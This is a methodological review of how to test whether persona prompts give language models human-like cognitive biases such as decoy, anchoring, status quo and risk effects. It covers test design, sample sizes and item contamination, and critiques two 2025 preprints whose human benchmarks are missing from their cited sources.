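A personality questionnaire may not measure the same thing in a model as in people. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 tended to agree both with items describing extraverts and with items describing introverts. They measured this as the gap in scores between the two kinds of item after reverse-scoring. A consistent respondent has a gap of 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything has a gap of 4. The gap averaged close to 0 for people, and was 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for the other two models. When the models answered the BFI-2 as many different characters, their answers also didn't separate into the five traits the way people's answers do.

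Those models are now outdated, and Serapio-García and colleagues got better results from GPT-4o. Its scores for the same trait on two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. But that was only 0.48 higher than the correlations between different traits, which must therefore have averaged about 0.42 in absolute value. GPT-4o distinguished the traits, but its scores on them tended to change together, so a tester should record all five scores for every persona.

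Some questionnaires include checks for careless answering. *MindShift* (2025) used one of these, the clinical inventory MMPI, to test the Qwen-2 and Llama 3 model families from 2024. The scores of large models almost always shifted in the direction the prompt called for, but some models answered so inconsistently that a psychologist would have discarded their results.

Even a coherent questionnaire profile predicts little about what the model will do. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire scores with behaviour in 12 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were significant, and 52% of those were in the direction expected from human research, compared with 50% expected by chance. Giving the models an agreeable persona strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness but had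 little or no consistent effect on how often they changed an answer to agree with a user. A persona with high self-control didn't clearly change their risk-taking in a card game.

Questionnaires and gambling tasks correlate at only about 0.06 in people, so a person's self-description wouldn't predict their play in a card game well either. The models were therefore not necessarily less coherent than people. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) accept this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a follow-up by largely the same team. They tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and added questions about specific intentions, such as how the model meant to play the card game.

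When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.22 in the card game and 0.47 in the test of agreeing with users. The best Big Five trait correlated at only 0.06 or 0.07 on these tasks and on a test of honesty, and none of these trait correlations was distinguishable from zero. But for neuroticism and the card game, the 95% interval ran from −0.10 to 0.15, which includes most correlations one would expect in people.

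The questionnaire and the task should be in separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answers may stay consistent with them. When Kocielnik and colleagues separated the two, the correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions steadier but didn't generally restore the link with behaviour.

A check on behaviour should measure something related to the trait but different from the outcome of the study. Serapio-García and colleagues had models write social media posts in character and used software to rate the personality in the text. The ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in people. This check is useful but weak, because a model told to be cheerful can get the expected rating by using cheerful words. Choices are harder to fake, so to check extraversion, a tester could offer the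 persona 50 pairs of plans for a free evening, such as a party or a film at home, and count how often it picks the more sociable plan.

### Build matched tasks

Every biased version of a question needs a version that differs only in the feature under test.

| Effect | Versions to compare | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | No decoy, a decoy for A, a decoy for B | Code confirms which option dominates the decoy |
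| Anchoring | Low anchor, high anchor, no anchor | The model can't already answer the question accurately |
| Status quo | Neutral, then each option as the status quo | Instructions and option wording stay the same |
| Risk | The same gamble with a range of sure amounts | The model can state the odds and payoffs correctly |

Writing down the decision rule in advance is as important as the control. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) preregisters its rule, although it tests a model that assigns labels to texts instead of one that picks products. Its plan adds five kinds of extra label, including an unrelated one, one similar to each of the original two, and a paraphrase of one of them. The unrelated label shows whether adding any option at all changes the choice. The plan also states which result would count as an attraction effect and which as the opposite.

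Option order can easily hide a decoy effect. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), six models from 2025 chose among three products. Listing a product first lowered its chance of being chosen by 16 to 37 percentage points, including 31 points in GPT-5. The average decoy effect in Huber and colleagues' human experiment was only 9 points. The six possible orders of three options should each appear equally often.

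The same experiment shows why the two main options have to be about equally attractive. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 91 percentage points in GPT-5 and 98 in OpenAI's o3. If a model already picks Phone A 99% of the time, a decoy can add at most one point. The tester can adjust the prices until the neutral persona picks each phone between 30% and 70% of the time, then use those prices for every persona.

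Code can check dominance in every item. If the attributes are scored so that higher is better, which means entering price as a negative number, D is a decoy for target T against competitor K when

T ≥ D on every attribute, T > D on at least one, and K < D on at least one.

The code should also confirm that neither T nor K dominates the other. These checks matter most when a language model writes the items, because a model asked for a slightly worse phone may also make it slightly cheaper, and then the target no longer dominates it. Code can't check dominance in verbal descriptions. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write products in five quality grades, had GPT 5.4 score the descriptions, and checked 10% of the scores by hand.

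### Use items the model hasn't seen

A model may reproduce a famous result because it has read about it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, the abstract of one of three papers on loss aversion. The papers reported that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily as gains. The models then decided whether to accept a series of coin tosses. Although the papers described loss aversion as a bias, the models showed more of it when the paper they were shown reported more.

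This is weaker evidence about training data than it looks, because the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided. It shows that a model can copy a published effect from its prompt, and a model could plausibly copy one from its training text too. In another experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models that people preferred 12 units of one invented currency to 11 units of another, with each unit worth the same. That preference is not evidence that people like the first currency more, but the models still came to favour it.

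Nobody knows how people answer newly written items. The highway budget item has good human data, but any large model's training data probably includes discussion of it. A tester can run the original alongside a disguised version, such as one about a school board dividing money between books and teachers. If only the original produces an effect about as large as the one in people, the model is probably reproducing the published result. If both do, the result is more convincing, but a precise comparison still needs people to answer the new version. Peng and colleagues collected human answers to new items on a large scale by bringing back people from an earlier survey for new studies, and they have published the data.

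### Count scenarios instead of runs

Asking a model the same question 1,000 times measures its answer to that question very precisely, but says little about other questions. Suppose a tester uses 10 scenarios with 100 runs each, and half of the variation in the answers is between scenarios. The 1,000 answers are then worth

1,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 20

independent ones. Yechiam and Tarabeih treated each of 100 sessions with the same prompt as if it were a separate participant. This is reasonable for studying one prompt, but a claim about loss aversion in general needs many different gambles.

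A decoy test under two personas has four cells: extravert and introvert, each with and without the decoy. If the target's share is around 50% and each cell has n independent answers, each share has a variance of 0.25/n. The trait's effect combines all four, so its variance is 1/n and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 / √n

With 100 answers per cell, the margin of error is about ±20 points, so a measured difference of 6 points is compatible with a true difference anywhere from −14 to 26. Reducing the margin to ±4 points takes about 2,400 answers per cell, or 9,600 across the four cells.

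Those answers have to be independent, but repeated runs of one scenario aren't. It is better to use every scenario in all four cells, calculate the trait's effect within each scenario, and average across scenarios. Suppose the true effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure). For a margin of ±4 points, the tester needs the following numbers.

| Runs per cell in each scenario | Scenarios needed | Total answers |
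|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 216 | 17,300 |
| 100 | 120 | 48,000 |
| Unlimited | 96 | Unlimited |

Asking many scenarios once each requires the fewest answers from the model, while repeating scenarios means fewer have to be written. But repeats can't make up for too few scenarios. With only ten, the margin of error can't fall below about 12 points.

Sun and colleagues asked each model their 8,800 main questions once. The questions covered only 100 products, and two questions about chef's knives are likely to have more in common than one about knives and one about jam. It is therefore safer to use the product, rather than the question, as the unit of analysis.

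### Compare the trait's effect with the human range

The gap between personas should be in human standard deviations, not the model's own, which are often smaller.

People one standard deviation above the mean in extraversion score 0.36 to 0.41 standard deviations higher on self-reported risk-taking than people one standard deviation below it, using uncorrected scores. If a model shows a gap of 0.95 with a 95% interval of 0.80 to 1.10, its effect is in the right direction but too strong. A gap of 0.02 with an interval of −0.05 to 0.09 is too weak. A gap of 0.40 with an interval of −0.10 to 0.90 is inconclusive because the interval is so wide, even though 0.40 is within the human range.

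Under the plan in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, an effect counts as negligible if its whole 90% interval falls inside a margin set in advance. A tester could likewise set a margin of 3 points for changes in a decoy effect. There is still no human figure for how much the trait changes the decoy effect, so the result would describe the model without showing whether it resembles people.

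Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran a test of this kind on anchoring. Pairs of models negotiated over 161 products from a classified-ads site, and each buyer and seller had a random level of every Big Five trait. In one condition, the seller was told to open with a price above its target. Each condition had 322 negotiations.

The high opening price worked on all four main models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5), all from 2024 or earlier. Takenami and colleagues scored buyers 1 for getting their target price and 0 for paying the most they could accept. The high opening price lowered the buyers' average score by 0.37 to 0.63.

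They then added the reasoning models o1 and QwQ and correlated each buyer's loss with its assigned traits. The 30 correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.10, and none was significant. For every trait, the average correlation across the six models was between −0.03 and 0.04.

These results rule out a strong relation, but noise could hide a modest one. Each buyer's loss is the difference between two single conversations, and the models' sampling settings made their answers vary. For GPT-4o, the losses had a standard deviation of 0.41, close to the roughly 0.42 expected if the two negotiations were unrelated. Repeating each negotiation many times with the same personalities would remove most of this noise. The result resembles the null findings in the largest human studies of anchoring, but it can't count as a match with human behavior because Takenami and colleagues know of no human study of personality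 and anchoring in price negotiations.

### Personas and risk in a shared decision

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, tested personas on risk-taking in a game. Players choose one of nine locations, worth from 1 point at location 1 to 81 at location 9. The chance that a predator attacks and takes 10 points also rises from location 1 to location 9, and players have to learn that chance from experience. Okada and colleagues fitted a number to each player's choices that equals 1 for risk neutrality and is lower for risk aversion. The 764 human players averaged 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.33.

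Okada and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024. They first compared three ways of writing a persona, each with five levels and ten runs per level.

| Persona text | Range of average risk preference | Range of average learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Big Five statements | 0.07 to 0.92 | 0.59 to 1.00 |
| Direct statements, such as being "moderately risk-tolerant" | 0 to 1.35 | 0.20 to 0.95 |
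| Attitudes and intentions about risk | 0 to 1.34 | 0.10 to 0.73 |

They chose the third method for their main experiment, partly because it covered a wider range than the Big Five statements. This suited their aim of creating partners who disagreed about risk. But for a comparison with people, even the Big Five personas were probably too strong. Their range of 0.85 is about 2.6 human standard deviations. If a trait correlates at 0.10 with choices in a task like this, people one standard deviation above and below the trait's mean differ in their choices by only 0.2 standard deviations, or 0.07 on this scale.

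A persona's wording was also a poor predictor of how strongly it affected the model's choices. One persona had instructions to choose the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly, which describes risk neutrality. It produced an average of 0.33, so Okada and colleagues used it as their risk-averse persona. Another was described only as generally avoiding risk and leaning towards the safer option, but with it the model stayed at location 1 on every trial of every run.

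Han and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear effect of a persona on risk-taking. But their persona was about self-control, their task was a card game, and they compared the persona with a default rather than with the opposite extreme. A result from one combination of persona, task and model doesn't carry over to another.

In the main experiment, 400 pairs played, 300 of them with two different personas, and the midpoint of the partners' choices determined the outcome. Partners moved towards each other, as people do. But the more cautious partner moved further in the model, whereas the bolder one did in people. People also responded to their partner's previous move, but the model showed no detectable response. If the test had measured only the average compromise, the model would have looked human-like.

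### Check for unintended changes

A persona can change a model's choice without changing the preference behind it. Okada and colleagues criticize the Big Five personas for also altering how the model learned. The other two methods did this too, and moved the learning rate over a wider range, as the table shows, so none of the three methods changed only risk preference.

Prompts meant to change one trait often change others too. Serapio-García and colleagues found that conscientiousness and neuroticism drifted the most when a prompt targeted a different trait. In Han and colleagues' study, the self-control persona raised conscientiousness even more clearly than self-control, and lowered openness and agreeableness. If openness falls along with the intended change, either could explain a drop in risk-taking. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*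 (2025) raises a similar concern about performance on unrelated tasks.

Carelessness is especially misleading in a decoy test. Suppose a neutral persona picks the target 40% of the time without the decoy and 49% with it, and never picks the decoy. A second persona has the same preferences but answers at random 30% of the time. It picks the target 43% of the time with two options and 44.3% with three, because its random answers are split evenly among the options. The random answers shrink the decoy effect from 9 points to 1.3, which makes the second persona look resistant to decoys.

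This is visible in the decoy's share, which rises from zero to 10%. A tester should report that share for every persona, along with refusals, answers in the wrong format, and the error rate on a few simple questions, such as which of two phones costs less. If any of these differ between personas, they could explain the difference in decoy effects, so the tester should rule them out before attributing it to extraversion.

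### Average effects in recent models

Tests of average effects are much easier to run, but few recent ones use the standard human tasks. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), for example, tested whether advertising copy could persuade three models to recommend an unknown brand over a famous one with identical specifications.

| Influence | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical need | 12 models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT 5.4 | The average model chose the premium product more than twice as often, according to Sun and colleagues |
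| A nudge towards one of three products | Six models from 2025 | Rises of 5 to 25 points, significant in four models, in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* |
| Anchoring, scarcity or loss-aversion wording in advertising | Three models in a 2026 study | The unknown brand won only 10% to 13% of the time, in *Incumbent Advantage* |
| Claims of expert authority or popularity in advertising | The same three models | The unknown brand won 50% to 73% of the time |

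The low figures for anchoring in advertising don't show that the models resist anchors, because a sales pitch gives a model a reason to be suspicious. In the standard experiment, the model is asked to consider a number and then make an estimate. The results also don't provide an anchoring index to compare with the human values.

Sun and colleagues' study is the most informative because it also tested why the choices changed. According to the theory they used, thinking of jam as a treat makes people care more about quality and less about price. Only 26% of the combinations of model and wording showed both changes, and about 25% would have done so by chance if each change were equally likely to go either way. The models' choices therefore shifted in the same direction as people's, but the models didn't reliably weigh price and quality the way the theory says people do.

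More reasoning doesn't reliably remove these effects. In the negotiations, the high opening price hurt QwQ's results less than those of Qwen2.5, the model QwQ was built on. But it hurt o1's results about as much as GPT-4o's, unless o1 had information about the seller's strategy. Sun and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes made models more sensitive to the wording. A tester should therefore report the reasoning setting, the exact model version, and the date of the test.

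For status quo bias, there seems to be no published test of defaults in models released in 2026.

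## Two published comparisons checked against their sources

Two papers from 2025 gave language models Big Five personas, measured their choices and compared the results with research on people. Both openly report results that didn't fit. But several of the human findings they use as benchmarks are missing from the sources they cite, and some of their scores don't measure what their names suggest. (Both papers are preprints, so later versions may correct some of these points.)

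### What He and Liu did

He and Liu tested four models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. Each model answered with no persona, with a persona high in one trait, and with a "reversed" persona low in that trait. They used an existing set of university admissions questions to test anchoring, framing, status quo bias and group attribution. Group attribution here meant judging the same student differently as a man or a woman. For decoys, risk, the endowment effect and sunk costs (continuing with something because of money already spent), they used GPT-4 to generate 4,585 new scenarios.

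Sunk costs and group attribution made almost no difference to the models' answers. The other six effects appeared, but varied greatly between models. With no persona, adding a decoy raised the share choosing option A by 13 percentage points in Llama 3 70B and lowered it by 39 points in GPT-4o-mini. Telling the models to be mindful of cognitive bias reduced the bias in some cases and made it worse in others. It tended to help most when the models had conscientious personas.

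He and Liu conclude that a persona's effect depends heavily on the model and doesn't always agree with research on people. Their data support the first claim, but whether the second is right depends on what the research on people found.

### Tracing the human claims

He and Liu write that high extraversion may enhance the decoy effect, citing *Changing Decisions*. In that study, 471 Italian students each made 12 choices between a safe option and a gamble. In one scenario, a ship with 1,200 crew hits a mine, and students choose between saving 400 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving everybody. A decoy for the gamble offers a one-third chance of saving only 900. The researchers also varied whether the options described people saved or people dying.

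The students did respond to decoys. The published comparison leaves out answers in which they chose the decoy. With those answers included, the target's share rose in three of the four combinations of wording and decoy, and by about 7 points on average across all four. In the fourth, 12% of answers were for the decoy, and the target's share fell by 6 points. This is useful evidence about the average effect, but the researchers didn't measure extraversion or any other personality trait. They suggested personality as a topic for future research.

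The source for the claim that conscientious people may resist decoys is *Cognitive biases and decision-making strategies in times of change* (Acciarini, Brunetta and Boccardelli, 2020), which reviews 52 articles on how managers make strategic decisions. It doesn't discuss conscientiousness or decoys. It does cover other differences between people, such as younger managers being more overconfident than older ones, and entrepreneurs being more overconfident than managers in large organisations.

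He and Liu report a mismatch with this claim because GPT-4o's conscientious persona had the largest decoy effect of its five high-trait personas, at 22.8 points. The mismatch is as unfounded as the match for extraversion, since there is no human result to compare with the model's.

The status quo claim is that open people may be more willing to embrace change, while neurotic people may lean towards the status quo. Its two sources are *Handedness predicts motivation to switch from the status quo* (Westfall, Corser and Jasper, 2014) and *Customer loyalty and status quo bias* (Zhuang, 2023), and neither title mentions openness or neuroticism. Oreg's questionnaire study would have been a better citation because it found small correlations in these directions, though only with how people say they feel about change.

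The anchoring claim is partly right. He and Liu cite Caputo for weaker anchoring in conscientious and open people and stronger anchoring in neurotic people. Caputo did find a weak negative correlation for openness, but the only other significant correlation was with agreeableness. In the regression, the standardised coefficients for conscientiousness and emotional stability were practically zero (0.016 and 0.008). The claim about neuroticism matches Caputo's hypothesis that emotionally stable people would be less anchored, which the data didn't support.

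Correcting the citation would change which personas count as human-like. GPT-4o's anchoring score rose from 11 points with no persona to 34 with an agreeable one. This is the opposite of Caputo's result, but it matches the finding of Eroglu and Croxton, who linked agreeableness to stronger anchoring.

The claims about risk are much better supported. He and Liu say that extraversion and openness go with risk-taking, and conscientiousness with risk aversion. They cite Weller and Tikir, along with a 2012 study of preadolescents by McGhee and colleagues. The large meta-analysis by Highhouse and colleagues found the same directions, although its evidence comes from questionnaires instead of choices between options.

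### The decoy result for extraversion

He and Liu report that extraversion strengthened the decoy effect in every model except GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage-point change in option A's share when they added a decoy. The last column gives only the size of the effect, because the published score for reversed personas drops the sign.

| Model | No persona | Extraverted | Difference | Introverted (size only) |
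|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −38.5 | −17.2 | 21.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.8 | 13.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.3 | 24.9 | 14.6 | 1.6 |

Two of the three supposed matches are differences of 1.6 and 0.4 points. With 1,000 to 1,300 scenarios for each bias, the margin of error on each difference would be about 5 or 6 points if the answers were independent. It could well be larger, since many scenarios are near copies. He and Liu also contradict themselves about Llama 3 70B, writing in the same paragraph that extraversion reduced its decoy effect.

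In GPT-4o, all five high-trait personas increased the decoy effect, and the extraversion persona increased it least. Its small increase may therefore come from having any persona rather than from extraversion.

Extraversion was the only one of the five traits that increased Llama 3 8B's decoy effect. But without the decoy, the extraverted persona never chose option A, while the model with no persona chose it 49% of the time. These starting preferences are so different that it is hard to compare how far the decoy moved them.

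Comparing extraverted personas with introverted ones is closer to what a human correlation describes. Here, both Llama models had a larger decoy effect with the extraverted persona, while GPT-4o had a larger effect, in one direction or the other, with the introverted persona. The result would be mixed even if extraversion were known to be related to the decoy effect in people.

### Phones that are not decoys

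In many of the phone questions, Phone C may not be a decoy. In He and Liu's template, Phone A has a 4,000 or 3,000 mAh battery and costs $800 or $900. Phone C has a 3,500 or 2,500 mAh battery and costs $850, $1,000 or $600. These values can be combined in 24 ways. The two phones have the same camera and memory, so only battery and price determine whether A dominates C.

| Phone C compared with Phone A | Combinations | Effect on the test |
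|---|---|---|
| Weaker battery, higher price | 9 | C is a true decoy for A |
| Weaker battery, lower price | 9 | C is a cheaper alternative |
| Stronger battery, higher price | 3 | C is a better but dearer alternative |
| Stronger battery, lower price | 3 | C dominates A |

The listed values, including those for camera, memory and Phone B's battery, combine to give 576 phone questions. If He and Liu used every combination equally often, only 37.5% of the phone questions (216 of 576) contained a true decoy. In another 12.5%, the supposed target was the inferior phone, which a sensible buyer would never choose. Other scenarios, such as hiring, may have been better constructed.

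The template also describes Phone C's battery life as "even lower", which is false whenever A has 3,000 mAh and C has 3,500. It labels the third option "Phone C (Decoy)". If that label stayed in the prompts, it revealed which phone was meant to be unattractive. A model trained on text about decoy effects might then avoid C, or might choose A because that is the usual result in such experiments.

### Risk scores that hide the risk-taking

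The "risk aversion" score is only the difference between the shares of risky choices under loss and gain wording, so the persona that gambles most can have the highest score. The table gives these shares in per cent for two of the models.

| Persona | GPT-4o, gain wording | GPT-4o, loss wording | GPT-4o score | Llama 3 70B, gain wording | Llama 3 70B, loss wording | Llama 3 70B score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
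| None | 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 9.7 | 52.5 | 42.8 |
| Extraverted | 59.4 | 93.1 | 33.7 | 84.0 | 100 | 16.0 |
| Open | 60.1 | 93.9 | 33.8 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Agreeable | 0 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Conscientious | 0 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurotic | 0 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 0 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

GPT-4o's open persona took the risky option more often than any of its other personas, yet it has the highest "risk aversion" score. In Llama 3 70B, the open persona always gambled and the conscientious persona never did, but both have a "risk aversion" score of zero. For this model, He and Liu describe the open persona as extremely risk averse, with a score of 0.428, but that figure is the amount by which the persona reduced the score.

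The raw shares of risky choices agree with research on people better than the scores do. In all four models, extraverted and open personas took more risks than the model with no persona, as in questionnaire studies of people. But the changes were very large. Averaged over the two wordings, GPT-4o's share of risky choices rose from about 4% with no persona to 76% with an extraverted one. In people, extraversion is only modestly related even to self-reported risk-taking.

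### Other problems with the scores

Giving GPT-4o a high-trait persona seems to remove its framing effect, but it also makes the model reject almost every student. With no persona, GPT-4o admitted 44% of students when asked whether to admit them and 50% when asked whether to reject them. With any of the five high-trait personas, it admitted between 1% and 4% under either wording. Rates this low leave little room for a six-point difference, but He and Liu count the change as a reduction in bias.

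The measure of a persona's effect can also hide large changes because it ignores the direction of the bias. He and Liu subtract the size of the bias with a persona from its size without one. On the status quo task, GPT-4o chose the default student 13.4 points more often than the average alternative when it had no persona, and 10.8 points less often when it had the open persona. Its preference for the default fell by 24 points, but the published change is 0.025, or 2.5 points.

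With the signs restored, the open persona shifted three of the four models away from the default, by 4 to 24 points, and shifted Llama 3 70B towards it by 3 points. He and Liu therefore understate how often their models followed the supposed human pattern for openness. This doesn't make the models human-like, because nobody has shown that defaults influence open people less.

The status quo task also has deeper problems. The model chooses one of four students, and the prompt identifies the default as someone who "previously worked with you", which is also information about the student. An admissions officer might prefer an applicant whose work they know, or avoid one to prevent favouritism. Llama 3 70B picked the default student only 1% of the time, which looks more like avoidance than indifference to the status quo.

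He and Liu describe a neutral version of this task, but their published score compares the default student only with the other three students in the version that has a default. If the default student is always student A, a model that prefers or avoids the first name on a list will appear to have a strong bias for or against the status quo. Samuelson and Zeckhauser avoided part of this problem by comparing each option's share with its share in a neutral version. For Llama 3 8B with no persona, the published shares for the four students add up to only 79%, so about a fifth of its answers apparently named none of them.

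The anchoring task has a similar weakness because its anchor is an earlier decision instead of a number. The model sees one student's profile and whether the university admitted that student, then decides on another. GPT-4o with no persona admitted 24% of students after an admission and 13% after a rejection. The earlier decision is evidence of how strict the university is, so following it may be reasonable. Llama 3 70B did the opposite, admitting 46% after an admission and 70% after a rejection, which might make sense if places were limited. Neither result is comparable with the results from Caputo's question about the Taj Mahal.

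### What Hartley and colleagues did

Hartley and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, used a better measure of risk preference. They described a gamble to GPT-4o and asked for the smallest amount of money it would accept instead or, for losses, the largest amount it would pay to avoid the gamble. These amounts are certainty equivalents, so the score has a clear meaning. The method also gave steadier answers than an earlier one that offered the model lists of sure amounts.

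They first used 56 gambles from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study, which gives the median answers of 25 graduate students. The table shows the answers for gambles that pay $100 or nothing.

| Chance of winning $100 | Average payoff | Students' median | GPT-4o's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 | $14 | $5 |
| 25% | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| 50% | $50 | $36 | $50 |
| 75% | $75 | $52 | $75 |
| 95% | $95 | $78 | $95 |

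The students overvalued the long shot and undervalued the likely wins, while GPT-4o gave the average payoff every time. Hartley and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is a risk-neutral, rational agent. But the prompt asked it to think step by step and give a reason before its answer, which probably encouraged it to calculate the average. The finding may not apply to GPT-4o in general. With no persona, it took the risky option only 1.5% to 5.9% of the time in He and Liu's scenarios about decisions such as medical treatment and investment.

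Hartley and colleagues then gave GPT-4o a different set of gambles, including some that mixed gains with losses, and fitted prospect theory to its answers. A gain of x has the value x^α, and a loss of x has the value −λ × x^β. An α below 1 makes someone more cautious about gains, and a β below 1 makes them more willing to gamble to avoid losses. A λ above 1 is loss aversion. Another parameter, γ, changes how much weight a probability p receives:

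w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ for gains at 0.61, which gives a 5% chance a weight of 13% and a 50% chance a weight of 42%. With their α of 0.88, a 50% chance of $100 is then worth about $37, close to the students' $36. Setting all the parameters to 1 gives $50, the average payoff.

The personas used Serapio-García and colleagues' adjectives at five strengths, with ten runs at each. The table shows how strongly the level of each trait correlated with three of the fitted parameters.

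| Parameter | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (gains) | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.04 | −0.25 | 0.01 |
| β (losses) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.24 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| λ (loss aversion) | −0.55 | −0.46 | −0.68 | −0.30 | 0.37 |

Openness had the strongest correlations with α and β, so more open personas were less cautious about gains and less inclined to gamble over losses. Agreeableness had the strongest correlation with loss aversion. Hartley and colleagues say that the openness result mirrors human behaviour, but they also report the opposite in an older model, GPT-4-Turbo, where α fell by 0.096 for each one-level rise in openness. In GPT-4o, it rose by 0.039. They warn that personality prompts may not be enough to give simulated investors a chosen attitude to risk.

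### Does GPT-4o's openness result match people?

Hartley and colleagues overstate the human benchmark. They write that openness accounts for 22% of the variance in risk propensity, citing Highhouse and colleagues, but that figure is for all five traits together. Openness alone explains 9%. If it explained 22%, its correlation with risk propensity would be 0.47 instead of 0.30, and people one standard deviation above and below the mean in openness would differ in risk propensity by 0.94 standard deviations instead of 0.6.

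They also cite the 2016 version of Rustichini and colleagues' study of truck drivers for the finding that openness is the main trait behind risk preference. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 2012 version, which attributed risk preference to neuroticism and cognitive ability.

The model's correlation of 0.63 can't usefully be called twice as strong as the human 0.30. A human correlation depends on how much people naturally differ, while the model's depends on which persona strengths the researchers chose and how much its answers vary between runs. If each data point were the average of four runs instead of a single run, the random variation would halve and the correlation would rise from 0.63 to about 0.85, even though the persona's effect would be the same.

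The result may have another explanation, because the low-openness personas include "unintelligent" and "unanalytical", and the high-openness ones include "intelligent" and "analytical". GPT-4o already tends to calculate average payoffs, so telling it to be unintelligent may make it calculate badly. A persona that calculated better would have α and β closer to 1. Both did rise with openness, and Hartley and colleagues report that no persona became risk seeking for gains or risk averse for losses, which would have required values above 1. But this explanation doesn't fit the opposite result in GPT-4-Turbo. Repeating the test without the adjectives about intelligence and analysis would help settle the question.

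Extraversion has a similar problem. Its adjectives run from "unadventurous" to "adventurous and daring", so part of its 0.28 correlation with α may come from telling the model to take risks.

Hartley and colleagues also look for human-like patterns in GPT-4o without a persona. On a personality questionnaire, it scored higher than a human sample on openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and lower on neuroticism. It was also slightly risk averse for gains. They count this risk aversion as consistent with its high conscientiousness and agreeableness, which go with caution in people, but not with its low neuroticism, which goes with risk-taking.

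But one model isn't enough to show a correlation, just as meeting one tall, cautious person wouldn't show whether tall people are more cautious. Every trait score is either above or below the human average, so some will fit the model's attitude to risk by chance. Finding out whether the scores and the risk-taking vary together would take many models or many personas.

The human data in the paper also do not contain the relationship that GPT-4o supposedly mirrors, because the risk parameters come from the 25 graduate students and the personality scores come from a separate sample of British adults. The wider evidence on openness comes mostly from questionnaires, which barely predict choices between gambles. GPT-4o's openness result is therefore in the same direction as people's self-reports, but there is no dependable human figure for the task that the model performed.

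### The human claims and their sources

| Claim about people | Cited source | What the source shows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion may enhance the decoy effect | *Changing Decisions* | Decoys affected 471 students, whose personality nobody measured | Unsupported |
| Conscientiousness may reduce the decoy effect | Acciarini and colleagues | A review of managers' strategic decisions that covers neither | Unsupported |
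| Open people may embrace change, and neurotic people may prefer the status quo | Westfall and colleagues; Zhuang | The first is about handedness and the second about customer loyalty | Unsupported by these sources |
| Conscientiousness and openness go with weaker anchoring, and neuroticism with stronger | Caputo | Weaker anchoring with agreeableness and openness, and no significant result for the other traits | Right only for openness, and other studies disagree |
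| Extraversion and openness go with risk-taking, and conscientiousness with caution | Weller and Tikir; McGhee and colleagues | Weller and Tikir link openness to social and recreational risks, and conscientiousness to seeing less benefit in risks | Right direction for self-reports, as larger studies confirm |
| Openness explains 22% of the variance in risk propensity | Highhouse and colleagues | All five traits together explain 22%, and openness alone explains 9% | Right direction, wrong figure |

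## When human behaviour is the right standard

Whether a language model should behave like people depends on its purpose. A model that stands in for survey respondents should make the same mistakes they do, while a model that helps someone buy a phone should avoid those mistakes. If researchers use a model to explain human choices, it has to make the same choices for the same reasons.

### One decoy result, several verdicts

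| Purpose | Standard | What success looks like in a decoy test |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating people | Human averages, spread and trait correlations | The decoy shifts the model's choices about as much as it shifts people's |
| Giving advice | A good decision, given what the user wants | The decoy makes no difference |
| Acting for someone | That person's own preferences | The model picks the phone the person prefers on reflection |
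| Explaining behaviour | The same behaviour for the same reason | The effect appears and disappears under the same conditions as in people |

Peng and colleagues included a decoy test in their studies of digital twins, models that answer as a particular person after reading that person's survey answers. The twins did not reproduce the decoy effect. As simulated shoppers they failed, but the same result would be a success for a shopping adviser, because a phone that hardly anyone wants shouldn't change which of the other two it recommends. (An adviser that always recommended the dearest phone would pass this test too, so it also needs a test of whether its advice is good.)

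A model whose choices shifted by 9 points, like those of Huber and colleagues' students, would get the opposite verdicts. But it still might not help explain the human effect, because it could have learned the result from published descriptions. Peng and colleagues found signs of this with defaults, where their twins showed a strong effect in a well-known published task but none in a newly designed one. A better test of explanation is to describe the phones in words instead of numbers, which usually removes the effect in people. If the model's effect remains, it probably has a different cause.

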